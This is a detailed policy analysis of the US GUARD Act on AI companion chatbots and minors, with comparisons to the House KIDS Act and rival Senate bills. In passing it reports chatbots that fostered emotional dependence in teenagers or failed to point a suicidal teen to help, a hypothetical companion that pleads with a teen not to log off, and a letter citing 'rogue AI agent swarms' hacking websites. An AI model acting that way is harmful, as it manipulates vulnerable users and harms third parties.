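The bill's provisions raise different legal questions, so a court could uphold some and strike down others. The table gives a rough estimate for the substitute.

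| Provision | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content crime | Strong | Minors have no right to obscene material |
| Ban on posing as a licensed professional | Strong | The claim is false and could mislead patients or clients |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Strong | It is short, factual and hard to dispute |
| Self-harm and violence crime | Fairly strong | It targets solicitation, inducement and coercion |
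| Notice about professional services | Uncertain | Some chatbots do offer the help they would have to disclaim |
| Age checks for adults | Uncertain | *Paxton* may not extend beyond sexual material |
| Companion ban for minors | Weak | It restricts lawful conversation and ignores parents' wishes |

The committee's rewrite made both crimes easier to defend in court. The original bill covered any chatbot that "poses a risk" of sexual conduct with minors, which would have threatened a great deal of lawful speech. Under the substitute, the sexual conduct must actually occur. The substitute's ban on erotic descriptions could still be too broad if prosecutors used it against, say, a love scene from a serious novel.

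The changes to the self-harm crime matter for a similar reason. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to encourage or advise suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting one. The bill as introduced used "encourages" and "promotes." The substitute's verbs are closer to conduct that the law already punishes, though that is debatable for "induces."

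Courts usually let the government require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but NetChoice has had success against warnings that go further. A federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies warn minors about effects on their health, Bloomberg Government reported. In a complaint against a similar Minnesota law, NetChoice (2026) cites that ruling and *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision, to support a right to refrain from speaking. Requiring a chatbot to say it isn't human is much easier to defend than requiring a warning about what social media does to a teenager's brain. NetChoice's letter also called the bill a "speech ban" on medical and legal advice, but the bill restricts chatbots from claiming to be professionals and doesn't forbid them to discuss those subjects.

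The phrase "emotional disclosures" in the bill's definition of a companion could be challenged as too vague. In the Arkansas case, Judge Brooks found that provisions making platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behavior were likely too vague, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026).

If a court struck down the companion ban, the age checks might fall too, despite the severability clause. Their main purpose is to enforce the ban, and a judge would have trouble justifying ID checks on adults if the checks no longer kept minors out.

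A successful lawsuit might also protect only some companies. The Arkansas order covers NetChoice's members, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block federal policies for everyone. OpenAI, Google and Meta could win protection through NetChoice while a small companion app outside the group still had to freeze its accounts.

### Have legal doubts cost the bill support?

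Senators have shown little sign of opposing the bill on constitutional grounds. No member of the Judiciary Committee voted against it, although the members had NetChoice's letter a week before the vote. Padilla had reservations about privacy and security, and Cruz was concerned about children losing useful tools. Both concerns overlap with the legal objections, but neither senator is on record as calling the bill unconstitutional.

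Blumenthal treated the First Amendment argument as a lobbying tactic. According to Medill, he said the committee should expect the companies to invoke it, along with free enterprise and "trust us."

Legal doubts probably had more influence on the text, since universal age checks and the "poses a risk" offense were two of the provisions most open to challenge. EFF says lawmakers narrowed the bill after criticism, which fits the timing. The new severability clause also suggests that someone involved in drafting the bill thought a court might strike down part of it.

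## What has the House done?

The House has not voted on the GUARD Act. The House version, H.R. 8623, was still in committee on August 10, 2026, with no recorded action since its introduction. But on June 29 the House passed a broader children's online safety bill, the KIDS Act. Its chatbot rules would require chatbots to give minors warnings and crisis information, but would not keep minors off AI companions or require age checks.

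### The companion bill, H.R. 8623

Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced H.R. 8623 on April 30, 2026, the day of the Senate committee vote. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was the only cosponsor that day. By August 10 the bill had seven cosponsors, four Republicans and three Democrats, according to BillTrack50, another bill-tracking site. Including Moore, that is eight of the House's 435 members, compared with 20 of 100 senators backing the Senate bill.

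Outside groups were quicker to support the bill. In an announcement from the Office of Congressman Blake Moore (2026), Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation said the bill had the "sharp teeth" to deal with exploitation by AI. The Alliance for a Better Future argued that chatbots need more safeguards because they can do so much, such as switch from tutor to therapist.

The House sent H.R. 8623 to its Judiciary Committee and its Energy and Commerce Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction. Judiciary handles changes to the federal criminal code, to which the bill would add two crimes, and Energy and Commerce handles most consumer protection and internet bills. BillTrack50 showed no action by either committee as of August 10. The unanimous House committee vote in May that FastDemocracy lists for a "GUARD Act" was on H.R. 2978, the unrelated fraud bill.

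#### Which Senate text it follows

H.R. 8623 copies the wording of Hawley's original bill, not the substitute, and changes only the year in the title. Moore and Foushee therefore proposed age checks for every chatbot on the same day that the Senate committee dropped them.

Timing probably explains this. The substitute became public only after the committee met, so House drafters may have had no newer text to copy, or they may have finished their bill before the Senate text was final.

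H.R. 8623 differs from the Senate substitute, although both are titled the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026. The title of Hawley's original bill is the same except for the year, which is 2025.

The House bill would require an adult who wants a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet to open an account and prove their age. The Senate bill would require this only if the chatbot counted as a companion. Some news stories wrongly described the Senate bill as requiring age checks for all chatbots, with fines of $100,000. That description fits the House bill fairly well.

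The House bill is tougher in a few places. It keeps the attorney general's subpoena power and the reminder every 30 minutes that a chatbot isn't human, and its self-harm offense protects adults as well as minors. But it also includes the original "poses a risk" offense on sexual content, one of the provisions most open to challenge in court.

#### What a companion bill can and can't do

A companion bill lets House members cosponsor the proposal and House committees work on its text before the Senate votes. They can hold hearings, find problems and build support, which saves time if the Senate later passes its bill. A companion also shows senators that the idea has some support in the House.

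The two bills move separately, however, so the Senate committee's 22-0 vote on S. 3062 did not advance H.R. 8623. Even if each chamber passed its own GUARD Act, the House and Senate would have to agree on a single text before it could go to the president, because one bill would require age checks for all chatbots and the other only for companion chatbots.

The House can pass the GUARD Act without H.R. 8623. If the Senate passed S. 3062, the House could vote on that bill directly and leave its own in committee. The companion bill's slow start is therefore a sign of weak support in the House so far, but not a procedural obstacle.

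### How the House passed the KIDS Act

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), came from the Energy and Commerce Committee. It combines more than a dozen proposals on social media, pornography sites, video games, privacy and chatbots.

The committee approved an earlier version in March 2026 with no Democratic votes (The Washington Times, 2026). On June 22, the chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, announced a deal on a new text. According to *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'* (Whitford, 2026), Republicans appear to have made concessions on how far the bill would override state laws and on when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

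House leaders took the deal straight to the floor a week later under suspension of the rules, a fast-track procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed 267-117 (Office of Congressman Frank Pallone, *Pallone Celebrates House Passage of Bipartisan KIDS Act to Protect Kids Online*, 2026). It received 11 more votes than the 256 it needed.

### What the KIDS Act says about chatbots

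The main chatbot rules are in Title IV, the Safeguarding Adolescents From Exploitative BOTs (SAFE BOTs) Act. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 29 prints the full text. The Act covers AI systems that companies market to consumers and that converse in ordinary language. It has no separate category for companions, so the providers of a homework assistant and an AI boyfriend would have the same duties. A website would not count as a chatbot provider solely because it has a chat function incidental to its main purpose.

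The rules protect users under 17, and only when the company knows or "should have known" their age. A company would have to do the following for them:

- **Say that the chatbot is an AI.** The notice must appear at the start of the user's first interaction with the chatbot, and again whenever the user asks.
- **Give details of a crisis hotline.** The chatbot must do this whenever the user brings up suicide or suicidal thoughts.
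- **Suggest a break.** The company must have reasonable policies to ensure this happens after three hours of uninterrupted use.
- **Stop false claims of a license.** The chatbot may not tell the user that it is a licensed professional unless that is true.
- **Address certain harms.** The company must have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and abuse, and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol to minors.

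The list of harms does not include self-harm, violence or emotional dependence. It defines sexual exploitation and abuse in terms of existing crimes, such as enticing a minor or producing child sexual abuse images. If a chatbot wrote an erotic story for a 15-year-old, that might not fall under any of these crimes, though it could lead to prosecution under the GUARD Act.

#### Age checks

The KIDS Act has no minimum age for chatbots. It says it does not require companies to collect age information that they don't already collect in the normal course of business.

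Companies might still decide to check users' ages. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts would probably read "should have known" as covering facts a reasonably diligent person would have discovered. A chatbot company that ignored a user's messages about eighth-grade homework could therefore be liable. Some critics of the package's social media rules, which use the same standard, argue that platforms would need to check ages to be safe from liability.

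The package does require age checks for websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Only visual material counts, so the rule might cover a companion site full of explicit AI-generated pictures, but not one where the sexual role play is all text.

#### Parental tools

Pallone told the House that the bill mandates "safeguards, parental tools, and policies" across social media, video games and chatbots. This is at best partly right for chatbots, because Title IV gives parents no controls, such as a way to block a companion chatbot, limit a child's time or receive an alert when a child mentions suicide.

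The parental tools are in the titles on social media and games. The social media title covers platforms that exist mainly to share users' own content and that let users find and follow one another. ChatGPT doesn't fit that description well. A companion app with public profiles and a library of characters made by its users might fit it, but its lawyers could argue that its main purpose is conversation.

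Guthrie said the bill's privacy rules would require a parent's consent before companies collect information from children under 14. If that covers chatbots, a company would need a parent's permission to store a 12-year-old's personal details, but apparently not a 15-year-old's.

#### Research and education

The KIDS Act would also have the National Institutes of Health run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The study would look for benefits, such as better social skills, and harms, such as isolation and self-harm. The FTC would have a year to produce guidance for parents, teachers and children on using chatbots safely.

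The study would address the gap that the psychologist Mitch Prinstein described to senators, and its results could matter in court if Congress later banned minors from using AI companions. But the report wouldn't be due until four years after the bill became law, so a child who is 13 today would probably be an adult by the time Congress could act on it.

### Could the KIDS Act replace the GUARD Act?

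The KIDS Act could not replace the parts of the GUARD Act that matter most to that bill's sponsors, because it does not ban AI companions for minors, require age checks for chatbots or create new crimes. The table compares the KIDS Act's chatbot rules with those in the GUARD Act as approved by the Senate committee.

| Point | GUARD Act (Senate substitute) | KIDS Act (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a minor | Anyone under 18 | For chatbots, anyone under 17 |
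| Minors and AI companions | Ban | No ban |
| Age checks | For every companion user | None for chatbots |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | To all users, at the start of each conversation | To minors, at the first interaction and when they ask |
| Crisis hotline | No requirement | When a minor mentions suicide |
| Breaks | No requirement | After three hours of nonstop use |
| Claiming a professional license | Ban covers direct and indirect claims to any user | Ban covers false statements to minors |
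| Sexual content for minors | New federal crime | Policies against exploitation and abuse |
| Pushing minors to self-harm or violence | New federal crime | No equivalent rule |
| Main enforcer | US attorney general | FTC |
| What states can seek in court | An order to stop | An order to stop, damages and restitution |
| State laws | Leaves equally protective laws in force | Overrides only conflicting laws and allows stronger ones |
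| Start date | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

Unlike the GUARD Act, the KIDS Act would require crisis information, suggested breaks, and policies on promoting gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol to minors. It would also let state attorneys general recover money for residents. A state that sued over a child's death could seek compensation under the KIDS Act but only an injunction under the GUARD Act. Before suing under the KIDS Act, a state would have to notify the FTC, and it could not sue a company over violations that a pending federal case already covered.

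If a 15-year-old talks to an AI romantic companion for two hours every night, the GUARD Act would require the company to close her account once an age check showed she was a minor. The KIDS Act would let her keep it. The app would have to tell her once that the companion was an AI, and again if she asked, but it wouldn't have to suggest a break because she would never reach the three-hour mark.

The cases that led to the GUARD Act also suggest how much the House rules would accomplish. Megan Garcia says the chatbot her son confided in never pointed him to help. The KIDS Act would have required it to give him a hotline number at that point. But Adam Raine had received such referrals from ChatGPT and ignored them. The KIDS Act doesn't specify what a chatbot must do after giving the number.

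#### Do the two bills conflict?

A company could comply with both the GUARD Act and the KIDS Act. The KIDS Act's provision that it doesn't require age data applies only to that act, so it wouldn't cancel the GUARD Act's age checks. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions, and the KIDS Act would govern the ordinary assistants they could still use.

The two laws would partly duplicate each other. Chatbots would have two sets of disclosure rules with different timing, and companies would answer to both the FTC and the Justice Department. A 17-year-old would be a minor under one law's chatbot rules but not the other's. Congress could fix these mismatches with a few edits.

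The political conflict is harder to fix. Members who voted for the KIDS Act can tell parents they have already acted on chatbots, so they may feel less pressure to pass a stricter bill. Energy and Commerce, which negotiated the milder rules, also shares jurisdiction over H.R. 8623. If its leaders backed that bill, they would have to explain why they now wanted age checks they had left out in June.

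#### State laws and lawsuits

The KIDS Act would set a federal minimum. It expressly allows state laws that give minors greater protection, so a state could still bar minors from AI companions. It also preserves state laws on contracts, injuries and defective products. Pallone said the wording was meant to let existing lawsuits continue, including those that parents and state attorneys general have brought against chatbot companies.

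The bill would also allow only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., to hear claims that it is unconstitutional. The GUARD Act has no such clause, so a group like NetChoice could choose among more courts to challenge it.

Title IV would probably be easier to defend than the GUARD Act's ban, since it mostly requires short factual notices. The Congressional Research Service says courts may apply a lenient test to required statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial."

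### Why senators rejected it, and how the House answers

The main Senate complaint is about social media. The Senate sponsors' version of the Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable care that their design features don't harm minors. The House included its own version in the KIDS Act but removed that duty. Platforms would instead need reasonable policies and procedures that address a list of harms.

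A regulator enforcing the duty of care could argue that a feature such as endless scrolling was unreasonably dangerous in itself. The House wording leaves out that duty, so the regulator would instead argue over whether the company's policies were reasonable and whether it enforced them. The Next Web's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) reports that senators say the duty gives the law its enforcement power.

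The act's Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, who also back the GUARD Act, called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" on the night it passed. They said that without the duty of care, companies would keep treating children as "profit centers" and leave parents to deal with the results (Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*). They also declared the bill "dead" in the Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026).

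Their objection applies to chatbots too, although they didn't say so in the statement. Title IV also relies on "reasonable policies," and its list of harms is shorter. Nothing in it clearly forbids a company from designing a companion chatbot that pleads with a teenager not to log off.

House supporters gave three main answers during the debate:

- **States can go further.** Pallone called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling" and said states could pass and enforce their own duty of care.
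- **Families shouldn't have to wait.** Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that the bill left things out but refused to hold out for a perfect bill that might never come.
- **The rules have to survive in court.** Trahan also said these were protections "built to last," unlike laws that judges strike down on the day they take effect.

The first answer is strong because the text protects stricter state laws, but it doesn't help a child in a state that passes none. The third answer fits how courts have treated age checks outside pornography. However, it explains the lack of a ban better than the gaps in the list of harms, because a company policy on chatbots that encourage self-harm would be much less vulnerable in court than a ban on companions.

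Some of the bill's supporters side with the senators. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician who sponsored the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act, voiced support for the package but kept calling for a duty of care and hoped that negotiations with the Senate would strengthen the bill. Kathy Castor of Florida, another Democrat who worked on it, said she wanted the Senate to adopt "a very strong bill."

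That negotiation looked difficult from the start. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that key senators saw little chance for the House bill in its current form. *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), a news report on Congressman Lieu's website, called the package's chances of passing both chambers "dim." The Senate received the bill on July 13 and sent it to its Commerce Committee, according to Kaamel, a company that blogs about online regulation.

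### What House leaders have said about AI bills

House leaders moved the KIDS Act quickly once the committee had a deal, so they are willing to bring some chatbot rules to a vote. They may also have wanted something in return. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP wrote in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that negotiators expected White House support, possibly in exchange for later help with a bill to override state AI laws. Neither side has confirmed such a trade.

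*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that would run past Election Day. Johnson had told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules.

Johnson was talking about AI regulation in general. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, and several members were promoting bills in response. He didn't say what he thinks of the GUARD Act, which he could treat as a child-safety measure, as House leaders did with the KIDS Act. But he ruled out a House vote on AI legislation before the election.

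That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill." Solender's article links to S. 2938, not the GUARD Act. S. 2938, by the same two senators, would set up a federal program to test and monitor advanced AI systems.

Johnson's September position covered only the period before the recess, leaving open whether the House would take up AI bills between the election and January 3. H.R. 8623 and the KIDS Act will both lapse on that date if Congress hasn't passed them.

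## What has happened on the Senate floor since May 2026?

Official records and news coverage through early December show no Senate floor action on the GUARD Act since the bill went on the calendar on May 11, 2026. They show no vote, no request to pass it by unanimous consent and no attempt to attach it to another bill.

The Senate could pass the bill in minutes if no senator objected. If one did, supporters would need 60 votes and about seven days of floor time. Thirty-two senators serving in September had either voted for the bill in committee or cosponsored it.

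### The record since May 11

The U.S. Senate calendar for September 15, the latest official evidence, still lists S. 3062 as No. 406. Bills leave the calendar when they pass, so the Senate had not passed this one in its first 127 days on the calendar.

The calendar wouldn't show a failed request for unanimous consent, because a bill keeps its place when a senator blocks the request. The Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates, would include the exchange. No report of a failed request has turned up, and journalists would probably have covered a senator publicly blocking a bill that bereaved parents were campaigning for.

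Almost nothing could have happened on the Senate floor in October. From October 5 to at least November 5, the Senate Periodical Press Gallery schedule lists only pro forma sessions, which are very short meetings, with no business to be conducted.

For the remaining periods, the second half of September and the weeks since the election, the evidence is mainly that nobody has reported anything. News that the Senate had passed the bill would be hard to miss, but a blocked request at the end of a long day would be easier to overlook.

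The Senate has also had other work since the election. On November 20, it planned to vote on confirming a federal trial judge in Texas and on limiting debate on a second Texas nominee, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery.

#### Is a wait this long unusual?

Many bills stay on the calendar for months, but some that were added after S. 3062 have already left it. The gaps in the September calendar's numbering give a rough idea of how many.

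Fifteen measures joined the calendar right after S. 3062, between May 11 and May 21. By September 15, eight of them were no longer listed, which normally means the Senate had passed or otherwise dealt with them. Of the next 135 measures, only seven had left the calendar. Some of the 135 had been added just a day earlier, but most had been there since June or July.

The carjacking bill that the Judiciary Committee approved on the same day as the GUARD Act was also still waiting, at No. 404.

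### What the sponsors have asked for

After the committee vote, Hawley demanded that Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, bring the bill to the floor immediately. Fox News reported that Hawley threatened to force the issue if necessary.

An individual senator has a few ways to do that, though none works well without the leader's help:

- **Ask for consent on the floor.** Hawley could stand up and ask the Senate to pass the bill on the spot. One objection would stop it, but the objector would have to speak up in public.
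- **Start a formal vote.** It takes 16 signatures to file a cloture motion, which asks the Senate to limit debate, and the bill has 20 sponsors and cosponsors. But by custom the majority leader decides which bills the Senate takes up, and Republican cosponsors might not want to defy Thune.
- **Offer the bill as an amendment.** Hawley could try to add it to a bill that the Senate was already debating. The leader can often prevent this by filling all the available slots for amendments first.

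Hawley doesn't appear to have tried any of these with the GUARD Act.

#### The September letter

In September, Hawley and Blumenthal sent congressional leaders a letter asking for a vote on S. 2938, their AI testing bill, not on the GUARD Act.

In their letter, Solender reported, the senators cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. They warned that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" and said that industry-led testing was not enough. These arguments concern cybersecurity and the most advanced AI models, and have little to do with teenagers and companion chatbots.

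A Senate leader can grant only a limited number of requests for floor time, and that month the two senators used theirs for a different bill, though the letter doesn't mean they had given up on the GUARD Act.

### How the Senate could pass the bill by unanimous consent

Most bills that pass the Senate do so without a recorded vote, and most of the work happens before anyone speaks on the floor:

1. **The sponsors ask their leaders to clear the bill.** Hawley would go to Thune, and Blumenthal to the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer of New York.
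2. **Staff contact every Senate office.** They send a message, known as a hotline, asking whether any senator objects to passing the bill. It usually has a deadline, which may be only hours away.
3. **Senators respond, or don't.** An office that says nothing by the deadline has in effect agreed.
4. **A senator makes the request on the floor.** If nobody objects, the bill passes.

The last step takes about a minute. In one exchange in the Congressional Record, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked for consent to pass a bill on benefits for public safety officers. The presiding officer replied, "Without objection, it is so ordered," and the bill passed.

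Moreno's request also replaced the version of the bill that a committee had approved with a new one by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. The GUARD Act's sponsors could likewise agree privately on a narrower definition of an AI companion with a senator who had doubts, then substitute the new wording and pass the bill in a single request, without sending it back to committee.

#### Holds

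A senator who doesn't want a bill to pass this way can place a hold on it by telling their party's leader in advance. The leader then usually won't make the request, because the senator could object to it on the floor.

Senators often use holds to get changes to a bill, or to get something unrelated, rather than to kill it. Padilla, for example, could place a hold and lift it once the sponsors had rewritten the section on age verification. Cruz could use one to ask for an exception for AI tutors. Both senators wanted changes when they voted for the bill in committee, but there's no evidence that either has blocked it since.

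Since 2011 the Senate has required senators to disclose their holds within two days of session, but the requirement is easy to get around. For example, a staff member can delay a bill without a formal objection by saying that the office is still reviewing the text. The lack of a public hold on the GUARD Act is therefore only weak evidence that every senator would let it through.

The public record also doesn't show whether leaders have ever run a hotline on the bill. If the bill failed this private check, its sponsors have a particular senator to win over, but if Thune never ordered one, they have to persuade him.

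### Two bills that passed within weeks

S. 736 also came through the Judiciary Committee. It reached the calendar after the GUARD Act and passed by voice vote 22 days later, in June.

S. 736 overtook the GUARD Act even though the committee approved it later. LegiList dates the committee's approval of S. 736 to May 14, two weeks after the GUARD Act's.

S. 3966 moved even faster. It was placed on the calendar on May 19 and passed by unanimous consent the next day, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3966*.

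| Bill | Joined the calendar | Result | Time on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3966 | May 19, No. 413 | Passed by unanimous consent on May 20 | 1 day |
| S. 736 | May 19, No. 410 | Passed by voice vote on June 10 | 22 days |
| S. 1572 (carjacking) | May 11, No. 404 | Still waiting on September 15 | At least 127 days |
| S. 3062 (GUARD Act) | May 11, No. 406 | Still waiting on September 15 | At least 127 days |

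Even a voice vote on a minor bill nearly always depends on unanimous consent, which the Senate uses to take up the bill and end debate before voting. So both of the bills that passed probably had no determined opponent.

Both bills were also easier to agree on, and the committee sent them to the floor without amendments. The start of S. 736's title in the Congressional Record suggests that it would raise a criminal penalty, and its whole text fits on one page of the Record. The GUARD Act would do far more, and several trade groups oppose it.

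The comparison shows that the Senate had time to pass Judiciary Committee bills in May and June. It doesn't explain why the GUARD Act wasn't one of them. A private objection, or a leader's guess that there would be one, seems more likely than a shortage of time, because passing a bill by consent takes hardly any time.

### How the Senate could pass it over an objection

If a senator blocked the bill, Thune could still bring it up under cloture. Cloture needs 60 votes, however many senators are present, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

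The Senate normally has to go through this process twice, because senators can hold up the decision to start work on a bill as well as the bill itself. Here is roughly how it would go if Thune began on a Monday and opponents used all their time:

| Day | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Monday | Thune moves to take up the bill and files a cloture motion on that step |
| Tuesday | Required waiting day, when the Senate can do other work |
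| Wednesday | First cloture vote, needing 60 senators, followed by up to 30 hours of debate |
| Thursday | Vote on taking up the bill, needing a majority; Thune files a second cloture motion, on the bill itself |
| Friday | Second waiting day |
| Monday | Second cloture vote, again needing 60 senators, followed by up to 30 more hours |
| Tuesday or Wednesday | Votes on any amendments, then on passage, needing a majority |

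That comes to seven or eight days of session. The Senate often finishes its week on Thursday, so the second waiting day could easily fall on Monday and delay the later steps. A dispute over the committee's substitute might require its own cloture vote and add a few more days.

Senators can also shorten the process. Opponents who expected to lose might give up some of their debate time in return for a vote on an amendment, and the Senate could then finish in two or three days.

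#### A recent example

The Senate's handling of a college sports bill in September shows how slow the first stage can be. S. 4668, which Cruz sponsored, joined the calendar on June 24, more than six weeks after the GUARD Act did. On August 8 senators agreed that Thune could hold the first cloture vote on the bill between September 15 and 23.

By the end of September 15, at least 60 senators had voted for cloture, which limits debate. On September 16, the Senate was still debating whether to take up the bill, and Senate Democrats' *Senate Schedule* (2026) lists the vote on that question for September 17.

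H.R. 3633, a bill on digital currencies, also had a cloture vote set for September 15, and it too had joined the calendar after the GUARD Act. Thune was therefore willing to spend several days that month on contested bills, but he chose bills other than the GUARD Act.

Debating the GUARD Act would also take floor time that a leader could use for votes on judges or spending bills. Senators could use the debate to raise difficult subjects, such as repealing Section 230. Klobuchar, Booker and Whitehouse called for repeal at the committee meeting, and they might want a vote on it.

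### How many senators support the bill?

The number of senators on record in favor has fallen from 33 to 32 since the committee vote because Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who voted yes, died in office. Darline Graham took over his seat on July 14, according to a U.S. Senate biography. She now sits on the Judiciary Committee but was not yet a senator when the committee voted.

| | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Total |
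|---|---|---|---|
| Voted yes in committee | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Cosponsors outside the committee | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Lindsey Graham | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **On record in favor** | **14** | **18** | **32** |
| Everyone else | 39 | 29 | 68 |

The list of cosponsors comes from the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2026), the bill as the committee reported it in May, and no later additions have turned up. The party totals come from the September calendar. Four senators on that calendar were appointees serving until voters could fill their seats, including Ashley Moody of Florida, who voted for the bill in committee. The November elections may therefore have changed those totals slightly.

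Supporters would need 28 more votes for cloture. They could bring the bill to the floor without any new Republicans if all the remaining Democrats and both independents joined the 32, for a total of 61. That would leave only one vote to spare, though, and the 14 Republicans among the 32 include Cruz, who wants to change the bill.

That kind of party unity isn't guaranteed either. Padilla is one of the 18, and some other Democrats may share his concerns about privacy. A more realistic way to reach 60 votes would be to combine support from both parties, as the committee vote did.

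#### What the other 68 might think

The other 68 senators mostly haven't had to take a position. The bill never came before them in committee or on the floor, and senators don't cosponsor every bill they would vote for. Busy offices often don't study a bill closely until a vote is likely.

The committee vote is some evidence that senators who haven't cosponsored the bill aren't mostly opponents. Before the vote, 13 of the committee's 22 members hadn't cosponsored it, and all 13 voted for it.

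The 13 senators aren't a perfect sample of the Senate, because they had heard from the parents, or at least been in the room with them, and knew the bill could still change on the floor. Senators who are now undecided would be voting on something much closer to a final law, after months of lobbying. Still, the Senate's 91-3 vote for an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act suggests that few senators want to vote against protecting children online.

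So the bill probably has more than 32 supporters, and it may well have 60. But the count doesn't measure how strongly they feel. A senator who would gladly vote yes may not care enough to ask Thune for a week of floor time.

### The rival bills in the Senate

Senators have introduced at least three other chatbot bills since late April. All would restrict how chatbots interact with children or give parents more control, but none is built around a ban like the GUARD Act's.

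| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main approach | Could a 15-year-old use an AI companion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban for minors, with age checks | No |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Cruz, Schatz | Family accounts and parental controls | Apparently, through a family account |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Curtis, Schiff | Rules for companies on safety, privacy and parents' role | Apparently, under those rules |
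| Kim-Husted bill | Kim, Husted | Parental safeguards and limits on what chatbots may do | Apparently, but not for romance |

#### The CHATBOT Act

The CHATBOT Act is the furthest along of the three. Cruz introduced it in the last week of April with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. Under the bill, children would use chatbots through family accounts that let their parents supervise them.

The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved the bill over the summer. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four child-safety proposals on August 5, covering addictive design and AI chatbots, and the bill was probably one of them. It doesn't appear among the measures that joined the Senate calendar in August, so the GUARD Act was still one step further along then.

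The CHATBOT Act gives parents control, which answers one of the main criticisms of the GUARD Act but creates others. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) set out EFF's objection that Congress would be choosing one way for every family to handle AI. EFF opposes this bill as well as the GUARD Act, which would override parents.

The family-account model also depends on parents having the time and knowledge to use it. A family account might have given Jane Doe, whose parental controls failed, a better view of her son's chats, but it would do little to protect a child whose parents pay no attention.

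#### The SAFE KIDS Act

Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23 with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), the bill would create a federal framework requiring chatbot companies to put children's safety and privacy first and to give parents more power.

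Curtis shares some of Hawley's worries, including about children who turn to chatbots for companionship and emotional support. He warned that the products could foster "unhealthy emotional dependence." But he wants companies to make chatbots less likely to cause that dependence, while Hawley wants to keep minors off chatbots that are designed to simulate a relationship or tend to do so.

A general assistant might be easier to regulate under Curtis's approach, because a rule against fostering dependence could apply whether or not the assistant counted as a companion. Someone would still have to define dependence.

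#### The Kim-Husted bill

On July 30, Senators Andy Kim (D-NJ) and Jon Husted (R-OH) introduced a bill on companion chatbots for minors. It would require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

This is the closest of the three to the GUARD Act, since it would forbid some of the same behavior. Kim and Husted's proposal would stop a chatbot from acting as a teenager's boyfriend, while the GUARD Act would also stop it from acting as her friend.

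The ban on romance would also cover conversations that aren't sexually explicit, which the GUARD Act's crimes might miss.

Husted, who sponsored the CHAT Act, is not a cosponsor of the GUARD Act. The new bill suggests that he still preferred a parental approach after the GUARD Act cleared committee.

### Do the rival bills help or hurt?

Senators who sponsor rival bills don't necessarily oppose the GUARD Act. Cruz and Schiff both voted for it in committee. The other four lead sponsors haven't cosponsored it, but nothing suggests that any of them has tried to block it.

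Their bills could help the GUARD Act by showing that senators from both parties think current protections for children are inadequate, which makes it harder for the industry to argue that Congress should do nothing. The bills also involve senators who weren't part of Hawley's coalition, such as Schatz, Kim and Curtis, and some of them might accept the GUARD Act as part of a compromise.

On the other hand, the bills give hesitant senators an alternative. A senator who dislikes ID checks can now support family accounts and still tell parents that help is coming. Ambrose of ITIF recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and more control for parents, and rejects blanket bans. A senator who agrees has more bills to choose from now than in April.

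They also give Thune a reason to wait, because spending a week on one chatbot bill makes little sense if the chairman of the Commerce Committee is promoting another. A leader in that position would normally tell the sponsors to work out a deal first.

The Kids Online Safety Act also competes for floor time. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on August 5. With the GUARD Act and S. 2938, Blumenthal had at least three technology bills that needed floor time by the fall.

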